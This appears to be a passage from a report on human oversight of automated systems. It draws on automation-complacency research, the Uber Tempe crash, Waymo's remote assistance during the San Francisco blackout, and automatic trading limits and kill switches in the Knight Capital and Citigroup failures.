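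How much of the work the machine does also matters. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and ranked the systems by their degree of automation, which rises as the machine goes from collecting information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system functioned, but when it failed they performed worse and knew less about what was going on. These losses were most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action.

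If a caseworker is supposed to catch mistakes, this is a reason for the software to present the evidence without a recommendation. Newer work on AI also supports this. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more and more on AI that gave them direct answers, and then failed to notice even obvious errors. The essay offers a plausible mechanism for office work, but it reports no effect sizes, so it gives little indication of how large the effect is.

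### When adding a person makes decisions worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest test of whether people and AI perform better together. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. The combination did much better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, leaned towards gains.

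The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the pair 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Apparently, only people who knew the subject could tell when to trust the AI.

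This is the reason for the third step of the procedure. If a person has nothing to add, her approval will on average make a good system slightly worse. AI has improved a great deal since these experiments, so people probably have nothing to add to more decisions now. But most of the experiments had people decide every case with the AI's advice, whereas overseers may only need to catch rare, severe errors, and average accuracy is a poor measure of how well they do that. People affected by a decision may also want a person to answer for it, even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

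### How long a takeover takes

Driving research has the best measurements of how long a person needs to take over from automation, because many car makers have planned to let drivers look away until the car signals them to take over. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. They define takeover time as the interval between the signal and the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

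One cited analysis of 520 cases from the literature found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across cases, and both of those extremes are themselves averages over several drivers. In records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, the average was shorter, at 1.14 seconds. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so a car that allows only the average time will leave many people without enough.

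Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies to find out what affects how quickly drivers take over from an automated car. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at something else. Age had no consistent effect. Response times varied more in situations where the average was slower, so it is hardest to predict how much time people need when they need the most.

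Even these figures overstate how well drivers take over, because they stop at the first input, which may be the wrong one, and because drivers in an experiment are usually expecting something to happen. Drivers also differ in ability. *Highly automated driving* (2025), a study of the mental abilities behind successful takeovers, found that working memory best predicted whether a driver avoided a collision.

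Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improve as the warning time rises above what the driver needs, but get worse if it rises too far, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, although nobody has yet shown that this works reliably on the road. Some cars give far less warning than even the average driver needs. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two vehicles approaching the limits of their lane-keeping warned the driver only about half a second before leaving the lane.

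### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own AI driving system. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed, which put her on the loop. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

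| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Had just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", an unknown object | Looked down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classified her as a bicycle, first standing still and then travelling along the next lane | Looked down |
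| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looked down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around, and held back from braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

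The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it kept treating her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber's rules kept the software from braking hard once it had recognised an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than a set limit (about 0.7 g), the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. It gave her no signal that it was waiting. If the car still could not avoid the crash within that limit after that second, the software would only slow the car gently and sound an alert, even though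 hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

Uber had left this braking decision to a person. Drivers take more than two seconds on average to respond to a clear request, but the operator received no request and had only one second. Her only chance was to be watching the road already. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

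The Uber operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident. She had completed the route in self-driving mode 73 times. The NTSB called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and noted that people become worse at catching failures as failures become rarer. Uber allowed its operators to drive for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break, many times longer than attention took to slip in Mackworth's experiment.

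Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking in self-driving mode, though these might have made up for an inattentive operator. It did so because Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other, and there was no way to prioritize between the two systems' braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so its results are optimistic, but it shows that automatic braking can prevent or soften a collision when there is too little time to hand control to a person.

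About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. A tablet had made the second person's note-taking easier, but it had not replaced a second observer. The company had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the footage. In the reviews it did carry out between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, then dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

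After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car, kept Volvo's braking switched on, removed the one-second delay and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Most of these measures would have been available before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to address complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged only the operator.

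### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks the law encourages this kind of arrangement. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and related documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

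Green argues that none of the three approaches works. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London believed that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges who overrule risk scores tend to do so to detain people, and they do this more often when the defendant is Black. The measures usually proposed to make oversight meaningful are not much more effective, since explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

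Green's more original claim is that requiring a person to check an algorithm's output lets courts and agencies put aside their doubts and approve it, although the algorithm is no better. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, had concerns about the accuracy and fairness of a risk score used in sentencing, but allowed it because judges could depart from it. When something goes wrong, the person who did the checking gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system all blamed the investigators.

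Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that it suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight has worked in tests, and the public would have to review and approve that case. If a system needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or not use it.

The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Much of the other evidence concerns officials who received little besides a score, so it is less relevant to caseworkers who can telephone the applicant. His argument also applies best to systems that make debatable predictions about people. An algorithm that balances a power grid doesn't need its legitimacy defended, although its operator can still use a nominal supervisor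 to avoid responsibility.

According to recent frameworks, oversight can work if certain conditions hold. The philosopher Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises them. The overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise when she should, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for instance) and want to do the job properly. The operator in Tempe had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, so she met the first condition and could have met the second. She lacked the motivation to oversee the car properly, as many people would in the job Uber had designed.

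Gaube and colleagues add that what oversight requires depends on its aim, which may be to take over from the AI, to catch its errors, or to do better with the AI than either could alone. The last aim is the most demanding, and the experiments that Vaccaro's team collected suggest that people making decisions with AI rarely achieve it. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave the work to the other. These cases are a useful test of whether the framework helps people plan oversight, but they don't test whether the oversight then prevents harm.

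Both sides reject oversight that exists only on paper, and the frameworks list roughly what an agency would have to prove under Green's scheme. The two sides disagree about whether the agency may use the algorithm before it has that proof. Green would not allow it, which seems right for decisions that can ruin someone's life, because staff can usually keep making those decisions themselves for a few more months while the agency runs the tests.

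### How to tell that a reviewer has stopped reviewing

An operator can test its oversight by measuring how often reviewers approve decisions, how long they take, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

Approval rates near 100% are a warning, but the operator can't interpret them without knowing how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a benefits system proposes 10,000 refusals a year. Experienced staff decide a random sample again without seeing the machine's answer, and the agency estimates from their decisions that 2% of the refusals, or 200, are mistaken. If its ordinary reviewers overturn only ten, they are catching at most 5% of the mistakes. The agency should not respond by demanding more reversals, because a reviewer who overturned 200 cases at random would match the 2% error rate but correct only about four of the mistakes. Green makes a similar objection to guidance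 that treats frequent disagreement as proof of meaningful review.

The time spent on each case is better evidence of whether reviewers are reading the file. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found it frustrating and ineffective. Others did better by concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answers that the AI tended to misjudge. An agency can time a few careful reviews and compare them with its records. If a proper reading takes four minutes and the median approval takes 20 seconds, at least half of the approvals were made without a proper reading.

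The most direct way to test whether a reviewer catches errors is to plant known ones among real cases. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage and recording whether the screener notices. The practice also keeps screeners alert, which matters because rare targets are easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching for tools in simulated X-ray images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

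Planted errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, and the operator must remove them before they affect anyone. Reviewers should know that the tests exist, but not which cases are tests. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because people would stop trusting it, and a reviewer who believes the planted errors are real could well start to overrule correct decisions. The operator also needs to plant enough errors, because a team that catches all 30 could still be missing up to about 10% of such errors (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 planted errors without a miss.

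If reviewers miss many of the planted errors, the operator can give them fewer cases, better information or a display without a recommendation, and then test again. If they still miss many, the operator should stop counting the review as a safeguard when estimating the system's harm. The operator then has to make the system safe enough to run without the review, or have people make the decisions again.

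## Staffing the people whom automated systems call for help

Robotaxi companies avoid supervisor boredom by having people answer requests from the cars instead of watching them. This only works if somebody is free when a request arrives. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco produced more requests than Waymo's staff could answer promptly, and some of its cars waited for a reply at intersections where the traffic lights were out.

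### What happens when a car needs help

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies described how remote assistance works in letters to Senator Markey. Waymo's software sends a request when more context might help, even if the car could confidently proceed without it. The request goes to an available assistant certified for that kind of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, while others require the assistant to suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to cross.

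The assistant sees the scene through the car's cameras and other sensors. At the robotaxi company Zoox, the display also shows the software's planned actions. The assistant can answer the question, approve the software's proposed path, or suggest another. The software still decides whether to follow the advice.

Vehicles behave differently while waiting for a reply, depending on the company and the situation. Waymo told Markey that replies take seconds on average, and that the software usually resolves the question before the reply comes. At a dark traffic signal, however, a Waymo car that has requested confirmation stays put until an assistant handles the request. Motional's cars stop before they request help, and the company may send someone out if an assistant cannot solve the problem. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

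About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where a signal takes 0.25 seconds to travel one way, compared with 0.15 seconds for those in the United States. Markey's office considers the longer delay a safety risk. The extra 0.1 seconds matters little when a person needs several seconds to look at the scene, although it would be a risk if the assistants were steering.

A wrong answer is a more serious worry. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, although all seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Human checks can therefore add risk as well as remove it, which is a reason for the software to request them only when necessary.

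Training and work schedules vary by company. Waymo makes its assistants recertify every six months, and Motional trains new ones for about 60 days. May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Answering short requests is probably less tiring than watching a screen that rarely changes, but 12 hours is still a long shift. The companies could show whether fatigue is a problem by publishing how often their assistants make mistakes late in a shift.

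### The San Francisco blackout

The blackout began with a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E. According to Smart Cities Dive, the outage became significant at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers. Nearly a third of the city lost power, and many traffic lights went dark.

The most detailed account of what the cars did is Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The company had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they crossed dark intersections without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual number and replies slowed. Some cars waited for replies at intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m., hurried to park the cars or return them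 to the depot, and resumed service the next day.

The driving AI mostly worked. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and it acknowledged that the checks needed to change to suit its current scale.

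The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One call spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, a report on a city hearing in March 2026. The hotline was the obvious backup when a car's request for help went unanswered, but the surge in requests slowed the hotline too. The full effect may have been larger. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the commission that San Francisco's records cannot give a comprehensive view of it.

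Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, an average of nearly two for each of its 829 cars in the area. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, also describes them as stoppages. SFCTA reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it must have counted stops, since Waymo had far fewer cars than that in the area.

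In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, which fits SFCTA's figure of at least 63 retrievals. Neither the number of stops nor the number of retrievals measures blocked traffic very well, because some stops had nothing to do with dark signals, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way.

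Waymo was slow to release even these figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that the company first told the commission the number of stalled vehicles was confidential, citing trade secrets. It published the number of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing it apologised for the disruption but declined to give its ratio of remote staff to operating cars, or to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. Its worldwide total of about 70 assistants doesn't show how many were free to answer questions about dark signals on the evening of the blackout. Its filing also leaves out the number of confirmation requests and how long replies took, so outsiders can't work out how short of staff it was.

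### Why average demand misleads

A company that usually has plenty of assistants can suddenly have too few. In the following example, the numbers are invented, except for Waymo's 70 assistants and 3,000 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request an hour, so the whole fleet sends 50 a minute, enough to keep 25 assistants busy. Because the cars run into trouble independently, the total stays fairly close to 50 a minute, and the company seems to have nearly three times the staff it needs.

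Then a blackout knocks out the traffic lights around 800 of the cars, and each of those cars sends a request every five minutes. Total requests rise to about 200 a minute. The assistants still clear 140 a minute, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait over four minutes.

An hour like this adds 9,000 requests to a yearly total of about 26 million, so it barely changes the average. To plan for it, the company has to estimate how many cars one event could affect at once, and how often each would then need help.

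The example overstates the backlog in one respect, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If the cars resume their usual pattern after each answer, the backlog levels off at about 300, with each car waiting about two minutes for an assistant. The backlog can be worse in practice. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have to free one car before the next. He has also seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and warns that these can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

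In a queue like this, hardly any car waits while requests stay below 140 a minute, but a backlog starts to build as soon as they exceed that rate, so there is little warning. This may be why Waymo's cars managed for several hours and then got into difficulty within an hour.

Better software could make a company more vulnerable to a surge in requests. Waymo told Markey that it uses request rates by city and time of day to plan its staffing, and that staffing will change as its cars need less help per mile. A company might halve its assistants because ordinary requests had fallen by half. If its software still requested confirmation at dark signals as often as before, the same blackout would add more than 100 requests a minute to the backlog instead of 60.

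### Comparing the remedies

The most obvious remedy is to keep more staff in reserve. In the example, 30 extra assistants would be enough to match the 200 requests a minute, but only if they started at once. If they logged in ten minutes late, they would stop the backlog from growing but would not reduce the 600 requests already waiting. They would also have nothing to do for most of the year. It would be cheaper to train employees who already have other jobs at the company. Waymo, for instance, has more than 100 specialists on call for major incidents, some of whom could presumably learn to answer a simple question about a traffic light.

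Giving each assistant several cars at once is less promising. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, gave 23 volunteers two minutes to guide between one and four simulated cars through roadworks. The volunteers could handle several requests at once, but they performed worse. Simplifying the task might help more. Choosing among paths that the software offered took at least three inputs per car at the normal zoom level, compared with ten for drawing the path with a mouse. Professional assistants would probably do better than these volunteers.

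Triage changes which cars wait without shortening the queue. If ten of the 200 requests a minute come from cars blocking an intersection or an ambulance, assistants can answer those almost immediately while the others wait slightly longer. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a fleet manager set the priorities while remote operators each help one car at a time. It cites research suggesting that one person cannot keep track of both a single car's surroundings and the whole fleet. The framework is based on the literature and discussions among experts, so it still needs testing in a real surge. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created its own triage system.

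Reducing the number of confirmations is much more effective in the example. If the software requested confirmation at only half of the dark signals, the total would fall to about 120 a minute and there would be no backlog. Waymo has taken this approach. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need confirmation less often, and the company gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

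However, Waymo's change removes a human check just when conditions are unusual. Whether that is dangerous depends on how often assistants used to tell a car not to cross, a figure Waymo should publish. If they almost never did, the check mainly caused delay. The change also deals only with blackouts, and the next surge in requests for help may have another cause.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and tow trucks had to remove some of them. Many people nearby lost their phone service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen human assistants could not free 100 cars at once anyway. Waymo blamed the traffic, so it is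 unclear how much the loss of phone service contributed.

Backup communications, such as connections through several mobile networks, would protect against one network failing, but they would not help if all the assistants were busy. Waymo says a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, but in a traffic jam there may be no such place within reach.

A company can also take cars off the road before they get into trouble. Zoox says that it reduces the number of available robotaxis when its assistants have too much to do. During the blackout, Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after the surge began. It acted earlier when a storm reached the Bay Area on 18 November 2026. It had already reduced its fleet when it paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.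 Several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded*). Pausing early leaves passengers without rides, sometimes when they most need them, but that is usually better than stranding them in a car in the middle of the road.

The last remedy is to let police and firefighters move driverless cars themselves. After a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance, forcing it to take another route. A police officer needed nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Minutes later, four or five more Waymo cars were holding up ambulances at an intersection. According to the Austin Chronicle, firefighters and police tried for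 several minutes to direct them with hand signals, but the cars moved only after responders contacted remote assistance.

Moving a car by hand is a reasonable last resort for one vehicle, but moving dozens would tie up a large part of a fire crew. San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that companies rely too much on first responders to move cars. California law already sets rules for how companies and first responders should work together.

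Fewer confirmations and earlier pauses seem the best of these remedies to start with, because they reduce the number of cars that need a person. Triage is also worth having, since it takes few resources and protects the most urgent cases. Reserve staff can then handle any remaining surge.

### When stopping is dangerous

A shortage of assistants matters largely because cars can do harm while they wait. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual practice of stopping when in doubt because it assumes everybody else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. They collected eleven public reports of trouble with automated vehicles, most of which involved stopping or blocking the way. In 2023, for example, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets. In another case, cars in Austin pulled over because of severe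 weather but partly blocked traffic. The collection is small and unsystematic, as the paper acknowledges, so it shows how stopping can do harm but not how often it does more harm than driving on.

Moving out of the way can also be dangerous. One of the eleven reports concerns a pedestrian in San Francisco whom a human driver had knocked into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The car stopped, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over, because it had failed to detect that she was underneath, so a rule that cars should always clear the lane would not have helped her. Tandon and colleagues wrongly attribute the additional harm to the car's sudden stop.

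Tandon and colleagues recommend that cars learn to follow directions from people at the scene. One system they reviewed recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions. If such a system worked reliably in smoke, rain and darkness, an officer could clear an intersection by waving, without calling anyone.

Smith would instead change the definition of a safe stop. For four years he has argued that the SAE standard should set minimum requirements for the minimal risk condition, so that stopping alone would not satisfy it. He would call a system Level 4 if the car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance. If the car just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks the system is arguably Level 3, which means it still needs a person ready to take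 over. By that standard, some of the Waymo cars that waited at dark intersections were probably Level 3, although nobody was behind the wheel.

A floor is a good idea, but it would need exceptions. A car whose brakes or sensors have failed may have to stop wherever it is, while one that is only waiting for confirmation should normally be able to pull over or turn onto another street, because its sensors and brakes still work. Regulators could reasonably treat the two cases differently.

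They could also require companies to show in advance what their fleets would do if nobody answered a call for help. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that involve local officials and cover lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and blocked roads. In iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, a reposted news analysis, Koopman argues that regulators should require a company that has handled a blackout badly to prove it can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a much harder test because it could cut off power and phone service and damage roads at the same time. Aurora's rule that a truck must stay safe without an answer is the right standard, though it is easier to meet on a freeway with a shoulder than on a city street with cars parked on both sides.

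## Setting automatic limits and stops for failures faster than people

A remote assistant usually has at least a few seconds to answer a waiting car. A faulty trading program can make thousands of trades in that time, so people have to decide in advance when it must stop and build that decision into the system. Most of the good evidence on automatic stops comes from financial markets, where regulators investigate failures and publish detailed timings. The official accounts of the best-known cases describe ordinary software following fixed rules and do not mention AI.

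### From the first limit to the last

The first controls, size limits and rate limits, act before an order or decision leaves the system. A size limit caps the size of a single action, such as the value of one order, and a rate limit caps how many actions the system may take in a given time. Either kind can produce a warning that the operator may dismiss or a hard block that the operator cannot override. A circuit breaker automatically pauses activity when a measured threshold is crossed. The last control, the kill switch, stops the whole system at once.

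| Control | Typical trigger | Who may override it | Cost of a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | An order or decision larger than usual | The operator who entered it | A few seconds, but frequent false warnings teach people to ignore them |
| Hard block | A size, rate or total that should never occur in normal work | Nobody on the trading desk; risk staff may release a blocked order in exceptional cases | A valid order or decision waits |
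| Circuit breaker | A sharp price move, such as a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index | No trader; the exchange reopens the market under fixed rules | Everyone has to wait, including people who urgently need to trade |
| Kill switch | A breached loss limit, or a person's judgment that the system is out of control | Designated staff, who decide when to restart | All service stops, and a trading firm may be left holding risky positions |

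The same controls work outside finance. In the earlier example of a benefits agency, a faulty program suspended 20 payments a minute and did $40,000 of harm in the 40 minutes staff took to stop it. If the agency normally suspends about 30 payments a day, it could make the program halt at 60. The faulty program would then stop after three minutes and $3,000 of harm. On an unusually busy day the limit might stop valid suspensions, but the agency would then just keep paying a few people until a caseworker had checked their files. After an outage in October 2025, Amazon's cloud division added a similar limit on how much capacity an automatic failover can remove.

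### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

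The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but had left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 it installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme and reused the on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

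At about 8:01 a.m. on the day the scheme began, an internal system started emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, and someone could have prevented the loss in that time by reading one and taking the program offline. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran the old code, which no longer tracked when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. From 212 customer orders, the program made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

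The technology team looked for the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. New orders then activated the old code on those servers too, which made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight's loss of $460 million in 45 minutes averages $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a stop after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million, and a stop after ten minutes would have limited it to about $100 million. The real loss did not grow steadily, and its final size depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the shares. The first minute may well have cost less than the average, because most of the servers were still working correctly.

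Knight already had a $2 million position limit on the account that received the unwanted shares. The limit could have stopped the program even sooner, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. At the average rate these positions grew, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight knew how to build such a stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they reached a loss limit.

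False stops would have been cheap by comparison. If an automatic limit had wrongly halted the program once a month, losing $20,000 of business each time, it would have cost $240,000 a year. At that rate, the limit would pay for itself if it prevented one $450 million loss about every 1,900 years. An operator can do the same calculation for other systems, but the result will favour automatic stops less where stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for a hospital's electricity supply.

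Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send erroneous orders. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty, a small fraction of its 2012 trading loss.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

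Citigroup had many of the controls that Knight lacked, and they blocked most of a much larger mistaken order. On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

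The trader checked the total in a field that relied on a data feed, but the feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1. The field displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting 58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

The software then displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, reports that 65 of the warnings were about hard blocks, mixed in with hundreds that the trader could override. Another warning covered the order's total value but gave no figure because of the missing data. The trader overrode all the warnings that allowed it, without scrolling down. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

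| What happened to the order | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled it before it reached the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected it on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| It remained open until the trader cancelled it | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Before the cancellation, the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

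The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each stock separately. Any order below $2 billion and 200 million shares could pass, no matter how many others came with it. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket of shares, introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion by 2022. According to the FCA, the same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. Limits should therefore cover the total an operator could lose as well as the size of each action.

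The trading algorithm's normal operation also limited the damage. It was designed to spread the sale over the day, so in about 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. This gave the trader time to notice the mistake. The trader did so after checking the desk's risk at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

The people assigned to monitor the trading did not stop it. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. While the market was falling, the covering team phoned other desks to find out why. A second team, whose software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, emailed the covering team 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

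One automatic control was also too loose. It suspended trading in a stock only if the price had moved at least 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. A temporary change to a limit should expire automatically unless someone renews it.

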